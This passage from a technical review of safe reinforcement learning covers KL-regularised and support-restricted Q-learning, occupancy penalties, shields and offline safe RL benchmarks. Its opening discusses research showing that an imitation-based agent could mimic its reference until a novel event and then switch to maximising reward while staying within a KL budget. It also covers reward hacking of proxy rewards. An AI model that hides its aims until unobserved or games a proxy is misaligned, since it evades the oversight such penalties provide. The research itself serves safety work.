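For each explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour, there is a variant in which the demonstrator behaves the same way until some event first happens, and then maximises reward. Both fit the data equally well until the event. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least about a millionth of the original's. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward. By this argument, the switch adds at most 20 ln 2, or 13.9, nats of divergence in total, however long the agent continues, because the variant predicts exactly what it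 does.

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in any environment, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

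No real network is such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments confirm only parts of the argument. One experiment supports the idea of a one-off divergence. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, the average divergence per token fell, but the agent's empty replies remained about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with a limit of 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent behaves like its reference.

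### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

Many small changes in the same direction can also take an agent to states its reference policy rarely reaches. Suppose π_b pushes left or right with equal probability, and a new policy pushes right 55% of the time. Their divergence is 0.005 nats per step, which adds up to 2.5 nats over 500 steps. If the system becomes unsafe after 275 or more pushes to the right, this happens in about 1.4% of episodes under π_b and about half of episodes under the new policy.

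Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, conclude that a penalty should compare the states that policies visit as well as their actions. They study agents that optimise a proxy, a stand-in for the reward the designer really wants. The proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and they may differ by any amount elsewhere. The comparison uses each policy's occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that it spends in each state-action pair. If both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

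true gain ≥ (1/r) [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 2, the true gain is at least 0.43. The theorem applies only to policies that visit no state-action pair outside the base policy's support.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can provide such a bound in general. Their example is a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, with a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy's actions stayed close to the base policy's, with only a higher chance of giving slightly less insulin, but the patients' typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

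They then trained policies in this simulator with each kind of penalty and measured the true reward:

| Training | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 |
| Proxy reward, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Comparing occupancy instead of actions made far more difference here than replacing KL with chi-squared. The advantage of comparing occupancy was smaller in a traffic simulator, where penalties on actions also clearly improved on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty weight, which they chose using the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the weight this way.

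Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak against the worst true reward that fits the correlation. They solve for that worst-case reward and train the agent against it. In the numerical example above, their formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.43 to 0.46. Their method also requires shared support, because the true reward can be arbitrarily bad in state-action pairs that the base policy never visits.

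When π_b is perfectly safe, these bounds lead back to the support theorem. If the true reward includes a large penalty for crashing and the proxy omits it, the two are still identical on everything π_b visits, so r = 1 and the penalty term in the bounds disappears. A policy that stays within the support can then differ from π_b by any amount without losses in true reward that the proxy misses.

Two policies visit similar states if the discounted total K of their action divergence is small enough. The occupancy measure is the distribution of the last state-action pair in an imagined episode that ends at random, so the KL divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures is at most K. But an ordinary penalty doesn't ensure that K is small, and even a rarely visited state can carry a huge loss.

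An occupancy penalty would also be hard to add to Safe-Support Q-learning, which Lim and colleagues designed to avoid running the new policy while it is still learning. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' visits, which requires running the new policy during training.

### With neural networks and an estimated behaviour policy

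The contraction proof applies only when Q-values are stored in a table. With a network, the fitting step can enlarge differences that the backup has reduced, and neither Lim and colleagues nor Fox and colleagues prove convergence for networks. Sampling actions from a continuous range is less of a problem. If every Q-value rises by d, the N-sample estimate also rises by d, and raising some of the Q-values never lowers it. A backup that uses the average of this estimate is therefore also a γ-contraction, and its unique fixed point is no higher than the exact backup's.

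Errors in the Q-values weaken the improvement guarantee. If every Q-value is within e of the exact one, a policy built from them loses at most 2e of penalised value per step, or 2e/(1 − γ) in total. With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, its total could fall up to 10 below the guaranteed value. An inequality in Liu gives a tighter limit of 3e²/(4λ) per step when e is at most λ/2, which reduces the possible loss to about 1.9 at λ = 0.1. Fitting a normal distribution to the exact policy adds a further loss of λ times the distribution's discounted divergence from that policy. In practice, e is unknown for a network and can be very large for actions missing from the data.

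When a network estimates π_b, the guarantees on reward refer to the estimate instead of the real controller. In the earlier example, the limit on lost Q-value rises from 2.7 to 6.2 if the network estimates a good action's probability as 0.001 instead of 0.05. The improvement guarantee likewise ensures only that the learned policy performs at least as well as the estimated policy, which may perform worse than the controller that produced the records.

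Using a fitted network affects the support theorem most, because the theorem's condition could then hold only if every action were safe. If the improbable actions are masked, the theorem applies again only if all the remaining actions are safe in every state the agent can reach.

The KL bound on risk still holds, but ε must be the risk of the fitted policy. The offline variant never runs that policy, so its risk can't be measured directly. The records can still be used to bound it indirectly if the controller never fails. Let D be the total KL divergence from the controller to the fitted policy over one of the controller's episodes. With the controller as the new policy, the inequality between K, δ and ε gives ε ≤ 1 − exp(−D).

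For a deterministic controller with discrete actions, D is the average negative log-likelihood of a recorded episode. Suppose the fitted policy gives the controller's action a probability of 99.9% at each of 500 steps. D is then 0.5, which guarantees only that the fitted policy's risk is at most 39%. The real risk may be far lower, since a single wrong push in CartPole usually does no harm, but the fit to the data can't show that. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% would require a probability of about 99.998% at every step, which leaves almost none of the randomness the agent needs to learn about other actions. If the learned policy diverged from this fit by 1 nat, the bound on its risk would be 37%.

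## Tests on FrozenLake and CartPole

The safety guarantees are weak when a network has to imitate the behaviour policy, so tests are needed to show how the learned policy behaves. Lim and colleagues tested Safe-Support Q-learning on FrozenLake and CartPole. They checked whether the learned policy beats the behaviour policy, whether its Q-values match the returns it earns, and whether it is safer than policies from other methods that earn the same return. Each learning curve is an average over five random seeds.

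### FrozenLake

The standard 4×4 map in Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* has a start in the top left corner, a goal in the bottom right, four holes and ten ordinary cells. The only reward is 1 at the goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode. The shortest route takes six moves. Of the 44 possible moves, 9 lead straight into a hole.

Lim and colleagues tested Safe-Support Q-learning once with a hand-crafted behaviour policy and once with a policy fitted to safe records. Each time, they compared it with standard Q-learning trained with the same behaviour policy. Both methods learned policies that reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy did, but Safe-Support Q-learning improved faster and varied less between seeds.

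The faster improvement may have little to do with the new backup. If all Q-values start at zero, the learned policy equals the smoothed behaviour policy before any training, and the hand-crafted version of that policy already favours the best paths. A policy that takes the highest-valued action lacks this advantage, because all actions at the starting cell have equal Q-values until the reward has passed back through six moves. Weighting the standard Q-values by π_b as well would separate the effect of the backup from that of the policy formula, but Lim and colleagues don't report that comparison.

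The moves into holes kept a Q-value of zero under both methods because the agent never made them. This is harmless in FrozenLake, where a fall is worth zero anyway, so even the ordinary max ignores the holes. FrozenLake is therefore a poor test of the KL-weighted backup, whose main purpose is to stop falsely high values of untried actions from spreading. However, low starting values can hold back an agent that chooses its own data. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* gives the example of two actions that earn 0.1 and 1. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value first picks one at random, and half the time it gets the 0.1 and never tries the other. A fixed behaviour policy avoids this because it keeps trying all the actions it supports.

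Lim and colleagues also compared the Q-tables. They describe the standard Q-values as fairly uniform and too high near the holes, while the KL-weighted values rise smoothly along safe paths to the goal. But if the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, standard Q-learning can't overestimate any value here. Its entries start at zero, and a target can exceed the true optimal value only if the entries used to compute it already exceed theirs. Fairly uniform values are also correct when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, the best move is worth 1 in the cell next to the goal and 0.95 at the start. The KL-weighted values can vary more because they include penalties, which doesn't make them more accurate estimates of the reward. If λ is 0.1 and π_b takes the best move half the time, the value at the start could be as low as 0.61.

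These calculations assume that the ice isn't slippery, but Lim and colleagues don't say whether it is. Gymnasium's default is slippery ice, where an agent can't reach the goal without risking a fall. Even with unlimited time, the best policy on that map reaches the goal only about 82% of the time. Lim and colleagues say that both methods trained without visiting unsafe states. With the hand-crafted policy, an agent that regularly reached the goal could avoid those states only if the ice wasn't slippery, so the test probably covers the easy case, in which forbidding nine moves is enough for perfect safety.

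### CartPole

A CartPole episode lasts at most 500 steps, and the agent's return is the episode's length in steps. An episode ends early if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* lists a return of 475 as the reward threshold.

They compared their method with six others, most of them designed for learning from fixed data:

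| Baseline | Treatment of actions that are rare or absent in the data |
|---|---|
| DQN | None |
| CQL (conservative Q-learning) | Lowers their Q-values during training |
| BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) | Chooses only among actions like the recorded ones |
| IQL (implicit Q-learning) | Learns values from recorded actions, then imitates the better ones |
| TD3+BC | Adds an imitation term to TD3, a standard method for continuous actions |
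| BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) | Limits the policy's divergence from the behaviour policy |

TD3+BC and BEAR work only with continuous actions. All the baselines used the same behaviour policies as Safe-Support Q-learning, which makes the comparison fairer than letting each method collect its own data.

The method has six variants, which differ in the type of action, the source of the behaviour policy and, for continuous actions, the form of the noise. Lim and colleagues tested all six:

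| Actions | Behaviour policy | Return | Q-values against returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Hand-crafted | Optimal; most baselines failed or were unstable | Close match |
| Discrete | Fitted to safe records | Optimal; most baselines failed or were unstable | Close match |
| Continuous | Hand-crafted, mean-noise | Stable; BCQ and TD3+BC earned similar returns | Close match |
| Continuous | Hand-crafted, distributional | Stable; BCQ and TD3+BC earned similar returns | Close match |
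| Continuous | Fitted to safe records, mean-noise | Low; some baselines did better | Poor match |
| Continuous | Fitted to safe records, distributional | Low; some baselines did better | Poor match |

Lim and colleagues attribute the failures in the last two rows to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy. They add that some baselines gained from extrapolating beyond the data, which their own method tries to avoid. The method worked with continuous actions alone and with a fitted policy alone, so neither was enough to cause the failure. But the combination matters in practice because many real machines have continuous controls, and an owner without a trusted controller to adapt may have only records of safe operation to fit a policy to.

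To check the Q-values, Lim and colleagues compared the highest Q-value in a state with the return from always taking the highest-valued action. Some baselines gave almost every state the same value, and others gave values that were consistently too low or too high. BCQ and TD3+BC had more scattered values than Safe-Support Q-learning, even where their returns were similar.

The correct values for the KL-weighted backup are returns minus penalties, so they should be slightly below the returns, rather than match them exactly, if the agent departs from π_b. The test also uses a different policy from the learned one, because it always takes the highest-valued action and ignores the weights from π_b. A close match between values and returns is still good evidence that the values have not diverged, which is a common failure when networks learn from another policy's data.

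### Learning to balance without seeing a fall

Perfectly safe data contain little information about CartPole. Suppose that every recorded episode lasts all 500 steps. Every reward is then 1, and no push has a bad consequence. With γ = 0.99, a Q-value of 100 for every state and action fits all the data exactly, because 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The time limit also ends an episode, but it gives no useful information about which push is better. The KL-weighted backup doesn't change this, since the KL-weighted average of equal values is the same value. If all actions have equal values, the learned policy is the smoothed behaviour policy.

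The agent can therefore learn to do better than π_b only if some episodes end early. Lim and colleagues describe their behaviour policies as suboptimal, which in CartPole means that some episodes do end early. In each of those episodes, either the pole fell past 12 degrees, so the agent visited unsafe states during training, or the cart ran off the track, and the data were safe only because the definition of safety ignores the cart's position. Lim and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

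This may also help explain why the two variants failed. Their records are safe trajectories from a PID controller, and if the controller always lasted 500 steps, the Q-function had no examples of failure to learn from. It couldn't correct mistakes in the fitted policy, and its values would stay near 100 even when the learned policy soon failed. An imperfectly fitted policy would then cause the low returns and poor match between Q-values and returns that Lim and colleagues observed. The discrete version could have succeeded with the same records if its fitted policy was already good enough to balance the pole.

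Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can do well in this kind of task without useful rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents on fixed datasets, and for many of the agents they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. In simulated hopping and walking tasks, where a fall ends the episode, some algorithms still learned good policies from several of the datasets. These algorithms avoid unfamiliar states, and the robot was upright in most of the familiar ones. The effect was much weaker in a running task where every episode had the same length, and agents with wrong rewards usually did no better there than agents trained to imitate the data.

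For this reason Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. With Safe-Support Q-learning, a zero-reward control needs no training, because zero rewards give zero Q-values and the learned policy is then the smoothed behaviour policy. Running that policy would show how much of the CartPole score comes from the controller and how much from learning.

### Safety at equal return

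A policy that balances well usually has smaller pole angles than one that keeps falling, so a plain comparison of angles would mostly measure skill. Lim and colleagues therefore evaluated each model every 100 training episodes, sorted these checkpoints into bins by return, and compared the methods within each bin on three measures.

One measure is the largest pole angle in an episode. Another, which they call risk severity, is the average amount by which the angle exceeds a 7-degree margin:

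risk severity = (1/T) Σ max(0, |θ_t| − 7°)

Here θ_t is the angle at step t, and T is the number of steps in the episode. If the pole spends 10 steps of a 500-step episode at 10 degrees and otherwise stays within 7, the severity is 10 × 3/500, or 0.06 degrees. The remaining measure, the unsafe-episode rate, is the share of episodes in which the pole passes the 9-degree safety limit at least once.

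Safe-Support Q-learning had smaller maximum pole angles and lower unsafe-episode rates than the baselines at most levels of return, and its risk severity was low throughout. Near the maximum return of 500, its unsafe-episode rate was the lowest in almost every setting. The comparison is most useful near this maximum because all the policies there keep the pole up for nearly the whole episode and differ mainly in how far it leans.

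At lower returns the angles are harder to interpret. When the pole falls, the maximum angle is always above 12 degrees, but when the cart runs off the track, the maximum can be much smaller. For example, to hold the pole at a steady lean of 2 degrees, the cart has to keep accelerating in the direction of the lean. If it starts at rest in the centre, it leaves the track after about 190 steps, and the episode would count as safe on all three measures. A low average angle at a return of 190 may therefore mean only that, with this method, the cart runs off the track more often than the pole falls.

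Lim and colleagues describe the two failed variants as safe but too conservative. In CartPole, however, caution can't lower an agent's return. If the pole stays nearly upright but the return is low, the cart must be running off the track, which would be an accident on most real machines. A small constant error in the fitted policy's force could cause this. CQL also had small pole angles and poor returns in three of the six settings, perhaps for the same reason.

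Sorting by return also mixes different stages of training. A bin may contain an early checkpoint of a method that later improves and a late checkpoint of one that never does. At a return of 500, one method may contribute dozens of stable policies and another a few lucky ones. Comparing the final policies of all five seeds would be more practical, because it would measure the safety of the policies someone would actually use.

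The results support the claim that the method lowers risk, but not that it eliminates risk. Lim and colleagues say that violations remain small when they occur. It takes about 300 test episodes without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a policy's unsafe-episode rate is below 1%. The three measures also describe only the learned policies. The stricter safety claim for the method is about data collection, but Lim and colleagues give no unsafe-episode rate for the CartPole behaviour policies.

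### Comparisons still to make

None of the baselines uses a cost budget or a shield, a layer that blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them. Methods for fixed data are still reasonable baselines. Li and colleagues removed all transitions with a safety cost from a set of benchmark datasets and trained two ordinary algorithms on the rest. In preliminary results, these did about as well as the best specialised safe method for each task, so a cautious standard algorithm trained on safe data is already a strong competitor. But a designer who can build a safe behaviour policy may also be able to build a shield, and the experiments don't show which makes better use of the designer's knowledge.

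A shield would be easy to add to FrozenLake. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents crossed a frozen lake where 5% of moves slipped and a fall earned a reward of −1. Averaged over five runs, agents with a shield learned to finish the task, while agents without one stayed near the start. The equivalent baseline for Lim and colleagues would be standard Q-learning with the nine forbidden moves blocked during and after training.

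*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent with a filter that corrected unsafe actions had no violations in any run of two cart-pole tasks. On the balancing task, it earned 88.6 and an agent without constraints earned 88.5. An agent that adjusted a cost multiplier during training averaged only 34.0 and varied widely between runs. On the other task, an agent with a fixed penalty was unsafe in 18.3% of steps. The limit there applied to the cart's position instead of the pole's angle, so these results are not directly comparable with those of Lim and colleagues, but they show that zero violations is a realistic standard for a cart-pole test.

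A direct test of safety during training would plot violations against the amount of data collected. The benchmark suite *safe-control-gym* (2021) includes such a plot for cart-pole balancing. Two controllers that started with an inaccurate model of the system and improved it from data reduced violations with far fewer examples than a reinforcement learning agent with a safety layer. After training, all three performed about equally well. A perfectly safe behaviour policy would have no violations at any point on this plot.

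Repeating Lim and colleagues' experiments would involve some guesswork. They present the results as curves without tables, and don't give the values of λ, η or N (the number of actions sampled for each continuous target). These settings matter because, for example, λ has no effect on the Q-values when N = 1.

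## Other ways to restrict the backup

The KL-weighted backup depends on a behaviour policy that is safe and varied, and many designers don't have one. They may instead have a list of forbidden actions, a way to measure how close each state is to danger, or records that include accidents. Other methods use this information to decide which next actions count in the target.

In the example with three actions, L, R and U again have Q-values of 0.5, 0.9 and 2, and the 2 is an error. Some of the methods train a policy alongside the Q-function, and a policy trained on these values comes to choose U most often. Suppose it takes L with probability 0.1, R with 0.3 and U with 0.6. The average value of the next state under this policy is 1.52, of which 1.2 comes from U.

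### A rule supplied in advance

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the designer can supply a function that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. An unconstrained learner proposes actions, and a separate module, the Guardian, replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one before the agent carries it out. The agent's own experience therefore contains only permitted actions.

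The target follows the same rule. It sets the policy's probability for each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest to sum to 1. If U is forbidden, L and R get probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and the next state is worth 0.80, unaffected by the false value of U.

The agent follows a slightly different policy from this one. If R is the permitted action nearest to U, the Guardian turns every U into R. The agent then takes R 90% of the time, and the state is worth 0.86. The difference is small here, but it grows when the nearest permitted action is much better or worse than the others. In Atari games, where the actions are combinations of buttons, "nearest" has no obvious meaning.

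The target also contains an entropy term, as in soft Q-learning, but its sign appears to be wrong, probably because of a misprint. Cai and colleagues add the entropy bonus when they define the soft value but subtract it in the target, both in the text and in the algorithm listing. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the state in the example should have a value of 0.856, but the printed formula gives 0.744. Their formula for training the policy rewards entropy, so an agent built exactly as printed would learn to act randomly, and the target would then lower its value estimates because of that randomness.

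Their convergence proof uses the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over permitted actions, but the target they implement averages over the current policy instead. The proof shows that the backup with the maximum is a γ-contraction, so it has a single fixed point, the optimal Q-function under the rule. For a fixed policy, the averaged backup is also a contraction, because the entropy term is the same for both Q-tables being compared and cancels, whatever its sign. But its fixed point is the value of that particular policy, and the policy changes throughout training.

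When π_b gives positive probability to exactly the permitted actions, the KL-weighted target approaches the target in the proof as λ goes to zero, so a designer with a reliable rule for which actions to permit could use either method.

Writing the rule is the hard part, as the wrong pushes in CartPole showed. The proof also assumes that every state has at least one permitted action.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, their agent had a mean of 3.02 and a median of 1.25. The best competitor, EfficientZero V2, had 2.69 and 1.23. Breakout, where their agent scored 20 times the human level, accounts for about a quarter of their agent's mean. The comparison also favours their agent because it learned from recorded games as well as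 its own play, while EfficientZero V2 learned only from its own play.

These scores measure reward, not safety. A more relevant experiment kept the Guardian's control over actions but removed the rule from the target. Scores fell by 13% to 33% across six games. In Breakout and Qbert, this version did worse than one with no Guardian. Blocking bad actions while still counting them in the target can therefore be worse than not blocking them, although the scores have no error ranges.

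In the game Seaquest, Cai and colleagues also measured how many steps a trained agent took before its first violation. The median was 9,634, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. An active Guardian with a complete rule would have allowed no violations, so either the rule missed some dangers or the agent was tested without the Guardian's full protection.

The learner's own policy remains unsafe in any case. Its training covers all actions, and it may propose forbidden ones increasingly often if their extrapolated values are high. The agent therefore needs the Guardian for as long as it operates, as the quadrotor of Yun and colleagues needed its final layer.

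### A limit on estimated risk

A designer who can't list the forbidden actions may still be able to calculate or learn how risky each one is. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy to earn reward and another, the recovery policy, only to avoid breaking the safety rule. The risk of an action is the probability that the agent ever breaks the rule if it takes that action and then follows the recovery policy. If the risk is below a threshold, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

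The rule can depend on what happened earlier. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine that has picked up a diver must return to the surface within 30 steps. A small automaton tracks the number of steps since the pickup, and the agent's state includes the automaton's state.

The target for an action depends on its risk:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) if the risk of a in s is below the threshold, and 0 otherwise

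A forbidden action stays in the table with a value of zero. In the example, U drops from 2 to 0 and the maximum becomes 0.9. This works if rewards are never negative, which Goodall and Belardinelli assume in their convergence proof, because no permitted action can then have a negative value. With a penalty for every step, a forbidden action would have the highest value in the table, as the step off the cliff did earlier. The recovery policy would still block the action, but the false zero would spread to earlier states. One of their test problems, Media Streaming, has negative rewards, so the proof does not cover it.

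The thresholds for all steps in an episode must add up to no more than the total risk the designer accepts. With a 5% limit and 400 steps, dividing the limit equally allows a risk of 0.000125 per step. If the risks are correct and the recovery policy is safe enough at the start, the total probability of a violation stays within the limit whatever the other policy proposes.

The three modes of the method differ in where the risks come from:

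- In the exact mode, the designer knows all the transition probabilities and the computer calculates the risks before training. The agent is within the risk limit from its first episode.
- In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happened after each action, then calculates the risks from these estimates.
- In the model-free mode, the agent learns the risks directly in another table. An action's risk is 1 if the next state breaks the rule, and otherwise it is the estimated risk of what the recovery policy does next.

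The guarantees for the two learned modes are much weaker in practice. In the model-based mode, the number of visits that Goodall and Belardinelli require to every state and action grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is how many steps ahead the agent checks and ε′ is an allowed error smaller than the threshold. One of their grids has 400 states, H = 4 and a threshold of 0.000125. Even if ε′ were as large as the threshold, the formula would give about 400 billion visits to every state and action, before constants and a logarithmic factor. A sharper analysis would require fewer, because each cell has only a few possible successors.

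The convergence proofs for both learned modes also require the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often, including the fatal ones that a working safety mechanism would block, so neither mode can guarantee safe training in an unknown environment.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the modes on small problems with ten random seeds each. Media Streaming requires the agent to keep a data buffer from running empty, Bridge Crossing has lava on a slippery grid, Colour Bomb V2 has a rule about visiting cells in a certain order, and Mini Pacman has a ghost to avoid. Each result below is the share of safe episodes, followed by the average return:

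| Task and required safety | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming, 0.96 | 0.951; −21.4 | 0.985; −22.9 | 0.961; −21.7 |
| Bridge Crossing, 0.95 | 1.000; 1.00 | 0.998; 1.00 | 0.998; 1.00 |
| Colour Bomb V2, 0.99 | 0.997; 26.3 | 0.996; 23.2 | 0.979; 26.5 |
| Mini Pacman, 0.99 | 0.997; 0.995 | 0.984; 0.063 | 0.894; 0.912 |

The exact mode missed its requirement only in Media Streaming, and by no more than the standard error. It got more reward on all four tasks than ProbShield, another method that uses the transition probabilities. Knowing these probabilities clearly helped in Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states. The model-based agent was fairly safe there but almost never got the food, while the model-free agent usually got it but met the ghost in about one episode in ten.

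Each learned mode met the requirement in five of the nine combinations of task and rule if the requirement for Colour Bomb V2 is 0.99, as the results tables state. If it is 0.975, as the appendix states, the model-free mode met the requirement in eight combinations and the model-based mode in six.

A version with neural networks learned to play Seaquest from the screen. Under the 30-step rule, its violation rate was about one-seventh that of the same algorithm without protection (0.00025 compared with 0.0018), and it earned a similar return.

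### Records that include accidents

Some owners already have records of accidents, for example from human drivers, so a learner can estimate risk without causing new harm. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) developed an early method for such data in *Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It limits the expected total cost instead of forbidding every violation.

Staying close to data that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour isn't enough, because a policy that resembles the records will repeat some of the accidents. Deleting the unsafe records is safer but may discard useful behaviour. For example, a reckless driver might take an excellent route but brake too late, and a good learner could combine that route with a careful driver's braking.

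Their method learns a second Q-function, Q_c, for future cost. It then deliberately raises Q_c for actions unlike those in the data, so that unfamiliar actions also look expensive. To detect them, a neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress the recorded actions into a simple code. Actions with an unusual code count as unfamiliar. The target for the reward Q-function includes only next actions whose estimated cost is within the limit l:

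target = r + γ Σ π(a′) 1[ Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l ] Q(s′, a′)

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, if U has a high estimated cost, the next state has a value of 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. The Guardian's target gave 0.80 for the same policy because it rescaled the remaining probabilities. Here the 60% that the policy puts on U contributes nothing, which lowers the value of any state where the policy is still likely to choose a forbidden action. As in RECREG, zero is a pessimistic value only if rewards can't be negative, which Xu and colleagues assume.

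A large enough adjustment provably raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions to at least the limit. The proof assumes that each of these actions has nonzero probability in the data, because the adjustment divides by that probability. It therefore covers rare actions but not actions that never appear in the data. For those, the method relies on the autoencoder and on how the cost network generalises.

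A more recent method restricts the policy instead of the backup. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) represents the policy with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in several small steps. Training rewards the policy for imitating the data and choosing high Q-values, and penalises it when the predicted cost exceeds a threshold. To be cautious, the method uses the higher of two cost estimates. Both the reward and cost networks use ordinary backups, so risky next actions lose influence on the learned values only as the policy stops choosing them.

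Kushwaha and colleagues prove that the policy's expected cost exceeds the threshold by at most a few error terms. One is 2ηR/((1 − γ)λ), where η is the weight on reward, R is the largest possible reward and λ is here the weight of the cost penalty. With η = R = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ must be 2,000 to reduce this term to 0.1. The proof also assumes a known limit on the cost network's error for every state and action, including those absent from the data.

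They compared several methods on 12 simulated driving and running tasks, with three random seeds and 20 test episodes each. The rewards below are averages of their normalised results over the 12 tasks:

| Method | Tasks over the cost limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the records | 9 | 0.54 |
| Imitating only the safe records | 2 | 0.34 |
| BCQ with an adjustable cost penalty | 10 | 0.48 |
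| Xu and colleagues | 3 | 0.20 |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | 0 | 0.49 |

Xu and colleagues' method exceeded the limit on three tasks and earned near-zero or negative reward on seven others. Its indicator seems hard to tune, since it permits too much in some tasks and too little in others. The diffusion method stayed within the limit on every task and earned the highest reward of any safe agent on six.

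### A cap from a safety value

In all the methods so far, an action is either allowed or not, or the policy bears a separate penalty. Rao and colleagues instead build safety into the value itself. The designer supplies a safety margin g(s) for each state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The margin is negative in states that count as failures. A second Q-function, written W here, estimates the smallest margin the agent will encounter if it follows its current policy. Leaving out the disturbances that they also consider, the target is

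(1 − γ) min( r, g(s) ) + γ min( r + max Q(s′, a′), W(s, a) )

When the margins are large, neither minimum has any effect, and the formula becomes (1 − γ)r + γ(r + max Q), which equals the ordinary target r + γ max Q. When the policy is heading for a failure, W is negative and caps the value, however much reward the action would earn.

The size of the margins matters, because a cap can also hold down the value of a safe action. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1, the current margin is 4 and γ is 0.9. It can go over an edge, along a narrow but safe path, or along a wide one:

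| Action | Reward plus best next value | W | Target | Target with margins × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the edge | 8 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −8.9 |
| Narrow path | 8 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 7.3 |
| Wide path | 3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With the original margins, the robot chooses the wide path even though the narrow one is safe and better. Multiplying the margins by 20 removes the cap from the narrow path and keeps the edge negative. Rao and colleagues calculate a factor that is always sufficient. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a smallest safety value of 0.1 among the safe policies, it is about 1,000. They warn that factors this large can make training unstable, so in practice the designer has to tune the factor by hand.

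Their backup is a contraction when W is fixed, but W depends on the current policy and can jump when the best action changes. They therefore update W much faster than Q, and prove that, for Q-values stored in a table, training can converge to the best policy that stays safe forever.

The proof that training preserves safety applies only if the Q-values start close to a table whose policy is safe. In such a table, every action that risks leaving the largest invariant set has a value of −κ or lower, for some positive κ, and the starting table must differ from this table by less than κ/2. A table of zeros, the usual starting point, is off by κ, so the theorem doesn't show that an untrained agent becomes safe.

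In tests with neural networks, Rao and colleagues trained agents on 11 simulated control tasks while an opponent pushed the system towards failure. On each task, the average cost over 1,500 test episodes was at most 0.03. An agent with a separate safety filter also had low costs, at most 0.35, but earned less reward on 10 of the 11 tasks. Both agents scored almost the maximum of 1,000 on the other task, an inverted pendulum on a cart, without a violation.

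These results are for trained agents. An agent has to encounter negative or nearly negative margins before it can use W to recognise unsafe actions. With only safe data, W would not be negative for any recorded action, and its value for an untried action would be as unreliable as the Q-value it is supposed to cap.

### The data alone

Methods for learning from fixed data restricted backups before safety became a common reason to do so. They restrict backups to avoid estimation errors, and they need no rule, cost or margin. They allow an action if the data support it.

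BCQ, one of the baselines in the CartPole tests, trains a model of the recorded actions and considers only actions to which the model gives a high enough probability. In the version for discrete actions, the target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum covers only actions whose estimated probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely action's. In the original example, the behaviour policy takes L 70% of the time and R 30%. If the fraction is set to 0.3, R is included because 0.3/0.7 is about 0.43, which is above the threshold, so the state's value is 0.9. If the behaviour policy took R only 15% of the time, R would be excluded and the state's value would be 0.5.

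Unlike BCQ, the KL-weighted backup has no cut-off, so R could still raise the value when R's probability is 15%. BCQ's cut-off provides the masking that Safe-Support Q-learning would need if its behaviour policy were fitted.

BEAR keeps the learned policy within a certain distance of the data, measured by comparing samples of actions instead of calculating a KL divergence. This measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, is meant to depend mainly on whether the policy's actions lie in the same region as the recorded ones, which lets the policy favour an action that is rare in the data. But the limit isn't exact, so an unsupported action can still enter the target.

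Supported Value Regularization (2023) keeps the ordinary backup for supported actions and pushes down the Q-values of all unsupported ones. In effect, it maintains the pessimistic initial values that a neural network would otherwise soon lose during training. In the example, U would lose its false value of 2, and the maximum would return to 0.9. Unsupported actions still have Q-values, so the protection depends on those values staying below those of the supported actions.

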